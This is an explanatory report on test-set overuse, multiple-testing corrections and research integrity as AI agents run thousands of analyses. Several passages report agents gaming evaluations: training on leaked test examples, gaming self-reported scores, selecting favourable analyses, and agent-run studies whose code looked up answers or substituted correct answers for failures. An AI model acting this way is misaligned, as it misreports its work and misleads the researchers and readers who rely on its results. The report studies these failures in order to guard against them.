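By the late 2010s, researchers had been tuning image classifiers on the same public test sets for almost a decade, so scores on those sets could be expected to badly overstate accuracy on new images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this by following the original procedures to build new test sets for ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000 categories, and CIFAR-10, which has small pictures in ten.

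Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on the new ImageNet images and by 3 to 15 points on the new CIFAR-10 images, but the ranking of the models barely changed. Each extra point of accuracy on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one for ImageNet and 1.7 points for CIFAR-10. If the later models had improved only by overfitting to the old images, their gains should have shrunk or disappeared on the new ones.

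Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder. When they used only the easiest of their candidate images, the scores almost matched the original ImageNet scores. The old tests were therefore still good for choosing between models, but poor at predicting their accuracy on slightly different images.

Kaggle provides a cleaner comparison because it usually splits each test set at random. Contestants see their scores on one part during the contest, and the other part decides the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared scores on the two parts in 120 contests and found little or no overfitting. Even among the top entries, the effect was typically less than 1 percentage point of accuracy. Most of the exceptions had very small test sets or splits that weren't random. One contest, for example, scored entries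 publicly on only 209 items.

Overfitting sometimes changed contest results. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a physics contest with nearly 2,000 participants in which the team leading the public leaderboard finished eighth. The team said it had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. An AI agent told to maximise a score would do the same.

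### Why reuse did less harm than feared

The size of the test set was part of the reason. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, calculate that ImageNet's 50,000 test images are enough to score about 257,000 typical models to within 1 point, provided researchers choose the models in advance.

Real models also resemble one another. Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet models and found that, on average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images. If the models had made their mistakes independently, the figure would have been 62%. A thousand similar models offer far fewer chances for a lucky score than a thousand random ones, so the majority-vote attack describes normal research poorly.

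Researchers may also have been following something like the Ladder without meaning to. Blum and Hardt suggest that someone who only checks whether a new model clearly beats the previous best gets most of the Ladder's protection. Hardt and Recht agree that this habit and the similarity between models reduce overfitting, but don't think they fully explain why there was so little.

### Agents that keep asking for scores

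The main recent evidence on agents is reassuring. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, had Claude agents develop models on eight datasets, including census records, photographs and text. The agents made as many as several hundred attempts per dataset and saw their test score after each one. They could not open the test files, which held at least 5,000 items. On all eight datasets, the test scores stayed close to the agents' scores on a second test set that they never queried.

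Bertran and colleagues think this is because good models are easy to describe. They had another agent summarise each successful approach in at most 32 tokens (word fragments), then gave the summary to a fresh agent that had the training data but no access to the test scores. A summary that short can't hold much information about the quirks of thousands of test items, yet the fresh agent came within 5% of the original result, or beat it, in 38 of 41 cases.

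They also replaced the scores with a single bit showing only whether the agent's latest model beat its best so far. The agents did as well as before or slightly better on all eight datasets. For this kind of work, a custodian may be able to withhold exact scores without hurting the agents' performance.

The result was very different when Bertran and colleagues gave agents the test examples themselves and told them to maximise the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the score was more than 10% better than on unseen data, often because the agent had trained on the test examples. These gains disappeared when fresh agents worked from short summaries.

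*AIRA_2* (2026), however, warns that agents overfit as their search gets longer if they use the same data to guide the search and to choose the final model. It cites earlier experiments in which choosing the final model by its score on the real test, instead of on the agent's own validation data, raised the share of contests where the agent won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. This gap probably overstates the overfitting, because choosing by test score also favours models that were lucky on that test. *AIRA_2* attributes part of the gap to agents gaming their self-reported scores, which an outside custodian could prevent.

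Small test sets can mislead an agent after only a few attempts. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) describes an agent trying to improve how well a language model followed instructions. On a 50-item test, one version seemed to score 52% and the original 47%. The standard error was 7 points, so the gain could easily have been chance. When the agent switched to all 541 items, it found its training had made the model worse.

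No published experiment seems to have measured the damage when an agent queries one hidden test set thousands of times. Several hundred queries did little harm to large test sets, but that is weak evidence about the effect of 10,000 queries, or of an agent that discovers the majority-vote trick.

### A query budget for custodians

A custodian can set a safe limit by counting the models that an analyst might end up submitting. The analyst's next model depends on the answers so far, so each possible sequence of answers leads to one model. If there are at most M such models, the custodian could in principle have listed them all before collecting the test data. With probability at least 1 − δ, the score of every model on the list is then within

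√( ln(2M/δ) / (2n) )

of its true accuracy, where n is the number of test items. With 10,000 items, an error of at most 5 points and 95% confidence, M can be as large as about 10²⁰. This sounds enormous, but exact scores use it up after five queries.

| Answer to each query | Queries allowed before fresh data are needed |
|---|---|
| Exact score | 5 |
| Score rounded to the nearest percentage point | 10 |
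| Pass or fail, with any number of passes | 66 |
| Better than the previous best or not, stopping after seven improvements | About 6,700 |
| Pass or fail, stopping at the first pass | No practical limit |

These limits assume the worst possible analyst, so they are very cautious. The majority-vote attack would need about 500 exact scores to gain 5 points on 10,000 items, and an honest agent would probably do less damage. The limits also depend heavily on how much error a custodian will accept. Keeping the error to 1 point would take roughly 250,000 items. With 1,000 items, the formula can't guarantee an error within 5 points for more than three models, even if the analyst chooses them in advance.

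For large test sets, the fourth row of the table looks like the best compromise. It allows seven improvements, and the agents that Bertran and colleagues tested set a new best only about five times per dataset. Bertran and colleagues used the same limit, with 50 queries and 5,000 items, and calculated a maximum error of 2.4 points for the first model and 4.7 for the seventh. Allowing 5,000 queries would raise the seventh model's maximum error only to about 7 points.

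The custodian should count queries for each dataset rather than for each account or agent, because agents can share what they learn. Error messages should count too, because they can reveal answers. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), agents were learning to identify recited passages of the Quran, and the report on their failures initially included the correct answers. The researchers removed these before a second study and themselves scored the final programs on recordings the agents had not used.

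A custodian can also hold back a small reserve of test items and use it once, to check the final model. If 10,000 items are in regular use, 2,000 are in reserve and the model is about 75% accurate, its scores on the two sets should usually be within about 2 points of each other. A larger gap would be a good reason to replace the test set early, even if the agent had queries left.

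## Whether a full record of analyses can correct the reported result

A custodian who counts an agent's queries can work out how far to trust the next score. Researchers with no held-back data can try something similar by using the number of tests in an audit log to adjust their reported p-value. Standard formulas for this work well when the researchers fixed the list of tests in advance, but poorly on a typical agent's log, because the agent chose each test after seeing earlier results. Rerunning the agent on altered data gives a better correction, although it is expensive and depends on several assumptions.

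### Corrections for a fixed list of tests

The simplest method is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, as geneticists do when they test a million variants. Multiplying each p-value by the number of tests and keeping the threshold at 0.05 has the same effect. The correction works whether or not the tests overlap.

This is stricter than necessary if a few false positives among many discoveries are acceptable. The Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the false discovery rate instead. The analyst ranks the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank k at which the p-value is no more than 0.05 × k/m, and reports the k smallest as discoveries. Suppose 50 of 1,000 tests have p-values of 0.0025 or less. Chance alone would produce at most about 2.5 such values, which is 5% of 50, so all 50 count as discoveries. Bonferroni would have required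 each p-value to be 0.00005 or less.

Both methods require the total number of tests, but an agent that tests ideas one at a time often has to decide whether to build on a result before anyone knows that total.

### An error budget for tests in sequence

Statisticians have developed methods for this situation that treat the permitted error as a limited supply. *Online control of the false discovery rate in biomedical research* (2018) explains that each test uses up some of the supply and each discovery restores some of it, so testing can continue indefinitely as long as discoveries keep coming.

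A widely used version is LORD++, which comes from Ramdas, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Online control of the false discovery rate with decaying memory*. In the form given by *Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection* (2025), the threshold for test number t is

αₜ = γₜ s₀ + (α − s₀) γₜ₋τ₁ + α (γₜ₋τ₂ + γₜ₋τ₃ + …).

Here α is the limit on the false discovery rate, s₀ is the starting budget, and τ₁, τ₂, … are the positions of the discoveries made before test t. The weights γ₁, γ₂, … sum to 1 and decrease, so a discovery raises the next threshold most and later thresholds progressively less.

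Sargsyan applied a rule slightly stricter than LORD++ to the five ideas for improving a wine classifier. The rule returns α − s₀ to the budget for every discovery, whereas LORD++ returns the full α for each discovery after the first. The limit α was 0.05, and the first threshold implies a starting budget s₀ of about 0.005.

| Test | Idea | p-value | Threshold | Discovery? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tune a more flexible type of classifier | 0.00009 | 0.00027 | Yes |
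| 2 | Rescale the measurements | 0.048 | 0.00247 | No |
| 3 | Adjust the penalty for complexity | 0.00001 | 0.00057 | Yes |
| 4 | Use a polynomial classifier | 0.325 | 0.00290 | No |
| 5 | Drop some measurements | 0.138 | 0.00093 | No |

The second idea would have passed at the usual 0.05. Its threshold was far lower:

0.0116 × 0.005 + 0.0535 × 0.045 ≈ 0.00247.

The first part is what remains of the starting budget for that test, and the second is the reward from the first discovery. LORD++ would have given the same threshold here and led to the same five decisions. Even the Bonferroni threshold for five tests, 0.01, is more lenient than any in the table, because a sequential rule must reserve some of the budget for tests that may never happen.

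Sargsyan also simulated 2,000 hypotheses, of which 10% were true, and averaged the results over 100 runs. The table also includes calculated values for the two older methods' expected performance under the same settings.

| Method | False discovery rate | Real effects found |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold of 0.05 | 41% | 64% |
| Sargsyan's sequential rule | 1.1% | 29% |
| Bonferroni (calculated) | 0.1% | 20% |
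| Benjamini-Hochberg (calculated) | 4.5% | 40% |

The sequential rule nearly eliminated false discoveries but missed more than half of the effects that the fixed threshold found. Benjamini-Hochberg would have found more of them, but it can be applied only once all 2,000 results are available.

The guarantee requires that each p-value be independent of earlier decisions and valid when no effect exists, that each threshold depend only on earlier results, and that the analyst never exceed the budget. Sargsyan's software updates the budget with every test, and a computer-checked proof shows that rounding errors can't make the budget negative.

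Independence is much harder to ensure. *Asynchronous Online Testing of Multiple Hypotheses* (2018) calls the assumption "rarely justified in practice", and *Online multiple hypothesis testing* (2022) considers reliance on it a major shortcoming of almost all these methods. Two regressions on Card and Krueger's survey, for example, use most of the same restaurants, so an unusual sample affects both. Some methods allow for dependence between tests close together in the sequence, but *Online multiple testing with e-values* (2023) notes that they have no proven guarantee when the dependence is unknown, as it would be for an agent that keeps reanalysing one dataset.

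Ramdas and colleagues name two further problems, "alpha-death" and "piggybacking". In alpha-death, a long run of tests without a discovery leaves almost no budget for later tests. With Sargsyan's settings, if the first 99 tests found nothing, the hundredth would need a p-value of about 0.000002. In piggybacking, many early discoveries add so much to the budget that later thresholds become too loose. An agent could exploit this by first testing hypotheses that everyone knows are true. The overall false discovery rate would stay below 5%, but most of the surprising discoveries could be false.

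### Evidence that can be multiplied

The sequential rules above are used to decide whether to reject each of many hypotheses. An agent that runs several tests of a single hypothesis can combine the results using e-values. POPPER, the system that Fa and Culjak cite, calculates these from p-values. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) compares an e-value to the winnings of a gambler who bets one unit against the null hypothesis in a game that is fair if the null hypothesis is true. An e-value of 20 or more is enough to reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level.

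Researchers can multiply e-values from successive tests and stop whenever they like. With ordinary p-values, stopping early can greatly increase the rate of false positives. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* reports a simulation in which checking the results 100 times as the data came in produced false positives in 37.6% of studies.

Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, describe how POPPER works. One agent proposes a measurable consequence of the hypothesis. It sees the names and descriptions of the available data but not the data themselves. A second model discards tests that have too little to do with the hypothesis, and another agent runs the rest. POPPER converts each p-value p with a formula whose published results match

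e = 1 / (2√p).

A p-value of 0.01 becomes 5, and a p-value of 1 becomes 0.5. Three tests with p = 0.03 give about 2.9 each, and their product is 24, which exceeds the 20 needed to reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level. A single test would need a p-value of about 0.0006 to reach 20, so this flexibility greatly reduces statistical power.

In one example, POPPER tested whether the gene ZAP70 regulates interleukin-2, a molecule that immune cells use to communicate. The first test gave p = 1, which halved the evidence from 1 to 0.5. The second gave p = 0.0088 and raised it to 2.67. The agent could not complete the third, and the fourth gave p = 0.00047, for a total of 30.78. Judging by that total, the incomplete test also halved the evidence. Huang and colleagues allowed a 10% error rate, so the threshold was only 10. If the agent had left the first and third tests out of its record, the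 total would have been about 123, so this method relies on a complete log.

Huang and colleagues shuffled data columns to remove any real relationship, then measured false positives on the shuffled data. They compared POPPER with Fisher's method, an older way to combine p-values that assumes independent tests and doesn't allow for early stopping.

| Hypotheses | False positives, POPPER | False positives, Fisher's method | Real effects found, POPPER |
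|---|---|---|---|
| Published findings in six fields | 10.3% | 31.1% | 63.8% |
| Genes and interleukin-2 | 8.2% | 26.4% | 58.0% |
| Genes and interferon-gamma | 8.5% | 17.3% | 59.1% |

POPPER's error rates were close to or below the 10% limit only when it used a capable model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the relevance check. With the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, the error rate on the interleukin-2 hypotheses was 78%. With Sonnet but without the relevance check, it was 34%, because POPPER counted results that had little to do with the hypothesis. Fa and Culjak point to a false positive of this kind, in which a genetic association in one type of white blood cell was counted as evidence that a gene regulated something it did not.

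The agent that runs each test can also inspect the data before choosing a statistical method, so the choice may depend on the data, a problem known as forking paths. The low error rates suggest that this did little harm with Sonnet.

E-values can't correct the reported result when the record is an ordinary log of specifications. Multiplying e-values requires each test to add new evidence, and three nearly identical regressions on the same survey don't. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026) also points out that e-values correct for looking repeatedly over time but not for searching in many places. An agent that pursued 100 hypotheses and reported the one with the highest combined e-value would still need to correct for the other 99.

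### What a count of tests leaves out

Gunsilius and colleagues show that a correction based on a simple count of analyses can be far too harsh. When GPT-6.1-Sol analysed the restaurant survey, it reported a p-value of 0.027, counted 26 specifications, and applied a correction that raised the value to 0.70. Many of those specifications differed only slightly, so they did not amount to 26 separate chances of a false positive.

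The number of tests Sol reported also depended partly on chance variation in the data. It ranged from 6 to 194 on random subsets of the restaurants, and from 12 to 1,252 in 200 runs on the full survey with the state labels shuffled. A valid Bonferroni correction would have to cover every analysis the agent might have reported on other data, and the reruns produced 129 different ones. Sol's list of 26 was therefore too short to guarantee the error rate, although correcting for those 26 was enough to make the result non-significant. Correcting for as few as 38 would raise the p-value to 1.

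Agents also apply such corrections inconsistently. Sol reported the same analysis in all 49 simulated trials with a real effect on employment, but it corrected for 18 tests in 40 of the trials and made no correction in the other nine. In Sol's own reports, 30 of the 49 findings remained significant. With a correction based on how often Sol reported that analysis when no effect existed, 39 remained significant.

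Another experiment shows most clearly why a log may not be enough. Gunsilius and colleagues gave an agent 108 possible regressions on immigration and welfare, and one of three rules for choosing among them. All three rules led to the same regression on the full data, with p = 0.026.

| Rule | Correct p-value after allowing for the rule | Estimate from reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Always report this regression | 0.026 | 0.026 |
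| Report the most negative result | 0.038 | 0.035 |
| Report this regression if it is negative and significant, otherwise the most negative alternative | 0.350 | 0.366 |

An agent following the first rule and one following the third could leave identical logs with one entry, since neither rule requires another regression when the first is significant. The correct p-values still differ more than tenfold, because the two rules would have led the agent to act differently on other data.

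Miao and colleagues propose another way to use a record of many analyses, which is to compare the reported result with the results that agents with different assigned viewpoints got from the same data. Gunsilius and colleagues tried this on the finding that Luna wrote up for the pro-immigration think tank. About 12% of 811 analyses were at least as negative, so the finding was not unusual. But this comparison measures how typical an analysis is, not how strong its evidence is, and adding agents with more extreme views would change the percentage.

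### Rerunning the agent

Gunsilius and colleagues propose estimating how many times more likely the agent is to choose its reported analysis when the result looks good, then multiplying the p-value by that ratio. This method doesn't require a list of possible analyses.

1. The agent analyses the full data and saves a program that repeats only its chosen analysis.
2. The researchers draw many random subsamples, such as 200 of 2,000 participants, without using anyone twice in the same subsample. Duplicates could alert the agent that the data were artificial.
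3. They run the saved program on each subsample and sort the subsamples into two groups. In the favourable group, the p-value is at least as small as the one the agent originally reported.
4. They reset the agent and give it the original prompt with a subsample from one of the groups, repeating this many times for each group.
5. After each rerun, the agent describes its chosen analysis. Only then does it see the original description and judge whether the two match.

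If a₁ is the share of reruns that choose the original analysis in the favourable group and a₀ is the share in the other group, then

ratio = a₁ / (p a₁ + (1 − p) a₀),

corrected p-value = p × ratio.

If no effect exists, a valid p-value is p or smaller with probability p, so the denominator is the overall chance of choosing the analysis in that case.

A simple check uses the analyst who tests whichever group, teenagers or adults, shows the larger change in employment. This analyst's log has one entry, so a correction based on the number of entries would leave the p-value unchanged. Suppose the test on teenagers gives p = 0.05. If there were no real effects, the analyst would choose teenagers in 50% of all samples, but in 97.5% of samples where the test on teenagers would give p ≤ 0.05. Multiplying 0.05 by the ratio of these percentages, 1.95, gives a corrected p-value of 0.0975, which matches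 the 9.75% false positive rate for this way of choosing.

Luna's choices in the simulated employment trials depended much more on the results, and the median ratio was 19. At that ratio, a p-value of 0.002 becomes 0.038 and remains significant, but a p-value of 0.01 becomes 0.19 and is no longer significant.

Gunsilius and colleagues tested the correction on data with no real effects. A limited number of reruns gives an estimate of the corrected p-value, not its exact value, so they counted a finding as significant only if the estimate's upper 95% limit was below 0.05.

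| Data with no real effects | False positives before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| 400 datasets, with a known rule that usually picks the smallest of six p-values | 22% (calculated) | 4.2% |
| 99 simulated employment trials | 98% | 5.1% |
| 102 datasets from three published experiments | 97% | 5.9% |

The last two rates are rather uncertain because they are based on five and six false positives. The true rates could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 12%. In 19 of the 99 simulated trials, the original analysis was not chosen in any rerun, so the method gave no estimate and the researchers counted the finding as not significant. This helps keep false positives down but would frustrate a researcher with a real finding.

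The correction also misses some real effects. When the programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, the corrected test detected an effect 49.5% of the time, compared with 78.8% for a test of employment chosen in advance. For an increase of 9.6 points, the figures were 87.9% and 99.0%. Holding back half the participants and testing employment on them once would detect these effects about 50% and 86% of the time, so rerunning the agent has no clear advantage in power over a holdout. But an agent exploring the other half might choose the wrong outcome, and a holdout is no use once the agent has seen all the data.

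### Corrected findings from real studies

The correction makes a modest difference when the agent has less freedom or uses it less. Gunsilius and colleagues applied the correction to Luna's think tank finding and to four agents' analyses of the restaurant survey.

| Analysis | Original p-value | Ratio | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration, GPT-6-Luna | 0.012 | 2.42 | 0.030 |
| Minimum wage, GPT-6-Luna | 0.025 | 1.72 | 0.043 |
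| Minimum wage, GPT-6.1-Terra | 0.028 | 1.79 | 0.051 |
| Minimum wage, GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.027 | 1.98 | 0.053 |
| Minimum wage, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.041 | 1.00 | 0.041 |

The immigration finding remained significant even at the upper limit of its corrected p-value. Luna's minimum wage finding, an increase of about three jobs per restaurant, narrowly missed significance at its upper limit of 0.052. Sonnet showed no selection on these data, so its p-value needed no correction. Correcting for the 30 or so results it mentioned would have raised the p-value to 1.

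The theory assumes that each subsample is a small fraction of the data, but in these two applications the researchers used 150 of 410 restaurants and 16 of 46 countries, more than a third in each case. Subsamples this large partly repeat the quirks in the full data that led the agent to its original choice.

### Cost and assumptions

Each corrected p-value requires hundreds or thousands of agent runs. Gunsilius and colleagues used 240 or 640 per simulated trial, 1,000 for immigration and about 3,000 for Luna's minimum wage finding. They don't report the cost in dollars, but 3,000 runs would cost about $5,000 at the $1.68 per run in Miao and colleagues' experiment, which used a different agent and task. Choosing an analysis took an agent up to 157,000 times as long as running the saved program. Using a small pilot to decide how to divide the reruns between the two groups cut the number needed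 by a factor of three to five.

The researchers also need the original model, prompt, settings and data, so a log that preserves these is more useful than one that only counts tests. If the provider has withdrawn the model, nobody can repeat its choices.

The mathematical guarantee assumes that the agent describes its analysis accurately and correctly judges whether two analyses match. For the restaurant survey, a stronger model checked Luna's matches. The agent must also choose the original analysis reasonably often, which is unlikely after a request as vague as "find me something interesting". The units in the data must be independent, which excludes time series and maps of neighbouring places. The agent's preference for favourable results must also be about as strong on the full data as on the subsamples. A moderate effect that guides its choice in 2,000 people may be undetectable in a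 subsample of 200, and more reruns would not fix that.

The correction also covers only the agent's choices, because it assumes that a person wrote the prompt without using the data and never revised it. If a researcher tried five prompts and kept the one with the best result, the reruns would repeat only that prompt, and the corrected p-value would still be too small.

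## Whether the safeguards hold when machines run thousands of studies

If few of the tested hypotheses are true, most published findings could be false even if preregistered plans, holdouts and corrections make every study's p-value valid. AI agents can propose and test far more hypotheses than people can, and most of the extra ones may be poor.

### Ten thousand properly registered studies

Imagine 10,000 registered studies that follow their plans exactly. Each runs one test at the 5% level and has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, but only 1% of the hypotheses are true. The 100 true hypotheses produce 80 discoveries and the 9,900 false ones produce 495, so 86% of the discoveries are false. In general,

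share of discoveries that are false = (1 − π)α / [(1 − π)α + π × power],

where π is the share of hypotheses that are true, α is the significance threshold and power is the chance of detecting a real effect. The small studies in this table have about a sixth as many participants as the large ones.

| Studies | Threshold | Power | True discoveries | False discoveries | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
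| Large | 0.05 | 80% | 80 | 495 | 86% |
| Large | 0.005 | 50% | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Large, with 2.4 times the participants | 0.0004 | 80% | 80 | 4 | 5% |
| Small | 0.05 | 20% | 20 | 495 | 96% |
| Small | 0.005 | 5% | 5 | 50 | 92% |

A stricter threshold hardly helps the small studies, and the large ones lose 30 of their 80 true discoveries under it. As in genetics, it works well only with bigger samples.

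*Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) adds that findings become less reliable as more teams in the same field look for statistically significant results. This could matter for AI because models tend to have similar ideas. Bisht and colleagues found that 12 leading models from four providers converged on similar hypotheses. If ten groups tested each of the 10,000 hypotheses on separate data, and journals published any significant result, about 98% of the apparent discoveries would be false.

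The 1% is an assumption. If half the hypotheses were true, only 6% of the discoveries would be false. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes a search for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. Two of the three drugs picked by its Co-Scientist agent worked in human liver cells, while neither of the two picked by a Stanford researcher did. This is one success, reported by the agent's developer, so it is weak evidence of how often such hypotheses are true. Google DeepMind also warns that agents have made ideas easy to produce, while testing them remains slow and expensive.

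### Registering many plans and publishing one

A dishonest operator could exploit the same arithmetic by registering 100 plans, each for a sound test of a false hypothesis. About five of the tests would succeed by chance. The operator could then publish one of these with its genuine plan and never mention the other 99. The plan would predate the data and match the paper in every detail, so a reader who checked it would find nothing wrong.

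Zhu and Wang (2026), in *HLER*, describe a system that turns survey data into complete economics manuscripts for $0.80 to $1.50 in model fees per run. At those prices, getting one significant result from tests of false hypotheses would cost only $16 to $30, since it takes 20 tests on average. In HLER, a person chooses the question and later decides whether to finalise the paper. Zhu and Wang intend this as a quality check, but the person makes the final decision after seeing the results, so null results could be dropped at that point. HLER's agents also examine correlations between variables before they propose questions, so a plan registered after that step would not be blind to the data.

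A registry would have to know who operates the agents to close this loophole, since nobody could connect 100 plans from 100 unrelated accounts. GenRxiv, an archive for AI-generated papers, requires human authors with an ORCID iD, a personal identifier for researchers. This requirement helps, although a determined operator could recruit colleagues to lend their names.

The registry would also have to link plans that share an operator, a dataset or a hypothesis, which software could do if the plans were machine-readable. Readers would then see that the published study was one of 100 and could require a p-value below 0.0005 instead of 0.05.

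Readers would learn even more if every study had to post its results. In the registry of 10,000 studies, chance alone could produce about 500 significant results. Readers who saw only 575 significant results in total would know that most were probably false, though not which ones. Sponsors of clinical trials have often ignored the requirement to post results when nobody enforced it. A registry for AI-run studies could avoid this problem by running each locked analysis itself and posting the output, provided it had access to the data.

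Meta-analyses, which pool published studies, are a precedent for registering research that anyone can redo with almost no effort. Vaccaro points out that researchers widely endorse PROSPERO, a registry for such reviews, because there are so many choices about which studies to include.

### Formulaic papers from public data

Papers based on public health data are already being mass-produced, although it isn't clear how much of this AI agents are responsible for. Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, searched for papers that linked a single factor to a single health condition using NHANES, an American survey that aims to recruit about 10,000 people every two years. They found 341, in 147 journals. About four such papers a year appeared from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and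 190 in 2024 up to 9 October.

Twenty-eight of the papers reported a link with depression, and none corrected for the tests in the others. When Suchak and colleagues applied the Benjamini-Yekutieli method, a stricter version of Benjamini-Hochberg that allows for overlapping tests, only 13 links remained significant. The link with vitamin D, which Fa and Culjak also had two agents investigate, went from p = 0.032 to p = 0.153.

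The ordinary Benjamini-Hochberg method would have kept all 28, because every p-value was below 0.05 and the calculation counted only published tests. Nobody knows how many tests researchers ran, but the latest survey had more than 700 variables. If they had run 200 tests on depression and published only the 28 significant ones, Benjamini-Hochberg applied to all 200 would also have kept just 13.

Some papers also left out data without explaining why. Of 14 papers on one measure of inflammation, only four used all the available years. Data were available from 1999 to 2020, but of the two papers that linked the measure to diabetes, one used data from 2003 to 2018 and the other from 2017 to 2020. Suchak and colleagues say they can't tell which authors chose their years after seeing the results.

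Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, counted papers that used any of 36 health datasets. For nine of these, including NHANES and UK Biobank, the number of papers had grown much faster than forecast from earlier trends, and the titles had become more alike. Papers using the nine datasets rose from 7,655 in 2022 to 23,005 in 2025. The 2025 total was 11,577 above the forecast.

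These extra papers are not necessarily false. Spick and colleagues did not review them individually, and some of the growth may have legitimate causes, such as new data in UK Biobank. They can't tell whether the papers came from paper mills, which mass-produce manuscripts for sale, or from individuals using chatbots.

Spick and colleagues recommend combining controlled data access with compulsory preregistration. Controlled access alone looks like a weak barrier, since at least three of the nine datasets already required an application, credentials or a licence. Preregistration would stop authors from picking convenient years, but someone would still have to count the plans registered for each dataset. Suchak and colleagues suggest that data providers issue account numbers and require every paper to cite one, which would make that count easier.

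Some journals now ask authors to justify their use of public data. According to *Beyond “Epidemiological Alchemy” in the Era of Open Data and Generative AI*, this is unlikely to work, because AI can write the justification too.

### Dataset decay

Honest researchers working separately can also raise the chance of false positives from a shared dataset. *Dataset decay and the problem of sequential analyses on open datasets* (Thompson, Wright and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with two tests whose p-values are 0.001 and 0.04. A researcher who ran both would lower the significance threshold to 0.025 to correct for multiple testing, and would report one finding. If two researchers ran one test each, both would use 0.05, and together they would report two findings from the same data.

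Thompson and colleagues argue that researchers should still correct for multiple tests when time passes between the tests or different people run them. Otherwise, researchers could avoid the correction by waiting or by giving each test to a different colleague. An operator with a hundred agents could divide the tests among them in minutes.

Thompson and colleagues compared several ways to tighten the significance threshold as people reuse a dataset. In alpha-spending, each test uses half of what remains of a total error budget of 0.05. In alpha-debt, which they propose, the threshold is 0.05 divided by the number of tests so far.

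| Rule | 1st test | 10th test | 100th test | Chance of any false positive after 100 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | About 99% if the tests are independent |
| Alpha-spending | 0.025 | 0.00005 | Practically zero | At most 5% |
| Alpha-debt | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.0005 | At most 26% |

According to Thompson and colleagues, no rule can simultaneously keep the false positive rate stable, leave the data freely open and avoid penalising the people who share them. Alpha-spending halves the significance threshold for the original researchers, which discourages sharing. Alpha-debt leaves their threshold unchanged but lets false positives accumulate. Both rules require someone to count every test, which is very hard when anyone can download the file.

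The order of the tests matters too. If an agent ran 100 trivial tests one morning, the next researcher would face a threshold of about 0.0005 under alpha-debt and would have no realistic chance of a significant result under alpha-spending. But tests of unrelated questions need not be corrected together. Thompson and colleagues would correct tests together only if a single researcher running them all at once should have done so.

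### Charging for each test

Another approach is to require users to add new data to make up for the tests they run. *Generalized Alpha Investing* (2013) describes a "quality preserving database" that works this way, whose manager sets the significance threshold for each test.

In one example, researcher A needs 857 samples for a test at the 5% level with a 90% chance of detecting a given effect. Researcher B then runs a test at a threshold of 0.001. To keep the total error rate at 5%, the manager lowers A's threshold to 0.049, which would reduce A's chance of detecting the effect. B therefore has to add six samples or pay the manager to collect them, bringing the total to 863 and A's chance back to 90%.

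Such a charge would discourage mass testing. If each sample cost $100, B's test would cost $600, or 400 times as much as one of HLER's more expensive manuscripts. But *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance* (2016) points out that the scheme assumes the new samples are as good as the old ones and come from the same population. The scheme could suit a continuing health survey if conditions stayed similar, but not a historical dataset.

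### Archives that keep the failures

Two large experiments show what readers can learn when automated research leaves a full record. In *FARS*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a system that wrote 166 papers on AI without human help during the work. They kept the proposals, plans, code and logs, and published weak and negative results along with the successes. To keep agents from adding experiments, changing the criteria for success or claiming success too early, the software gave them one planned step at a time, and a separate agent checked how they meant to carry it out.

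Volunteers wrote 282 reviews of 140 of the papers. They found some strong work, but also narrow experiments, weak methods and problems with research integrity. Because Tang and colleagues did not select the papers for quality, these reviews give a fairer picture than the usual handful of successful examples.

A larger archive comes from *A Society of AI Scientists*, a November 2026 preprint by Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues. According to Maier's *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (2026), 35 laboratories ran 936 agents for twelve weeks, and the agents wrote 936 studies. A ledger linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files they came from. Agents audited some of the headline findings by recalculating them from these files, and reproduced every claim they tested.

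Only 22.6% of the studies, or about 212, reported support for their main hypothesis. Because the unsuccessful studies were also counted, readers can put a rough limit on how many of these findings were due to chance. If each study had run one test at the 5% level, chance would explain at most about 47 of the 212. This figure is only illustrative because the studies probably did not all work this way, but readers could not calculate it if they saw only the successes.

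The saved code contained errors that were not visible in the papers. In three submissions to an agent-run journal, the editor agent found a checking program that looked up the answers, a prompt that gave away what the model was supposed to discover, and a script that replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. Another agent then checked its own submission, found leaked answers and withdrew it. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer significant.

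### Publication bias in what AI learns

*Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) argues that AI systems learn from a literature that leaves out most failures. Many early studies supported ego depletion, the idea that using self-control leaves people with less of it, but a large preregistered replication found little evidence for it. An agent that retrieved only the early studies might propose the idea as a promising lead. If this happened often, agents would test more false hypotheses, and a larger share of their registered discoveries would be false.

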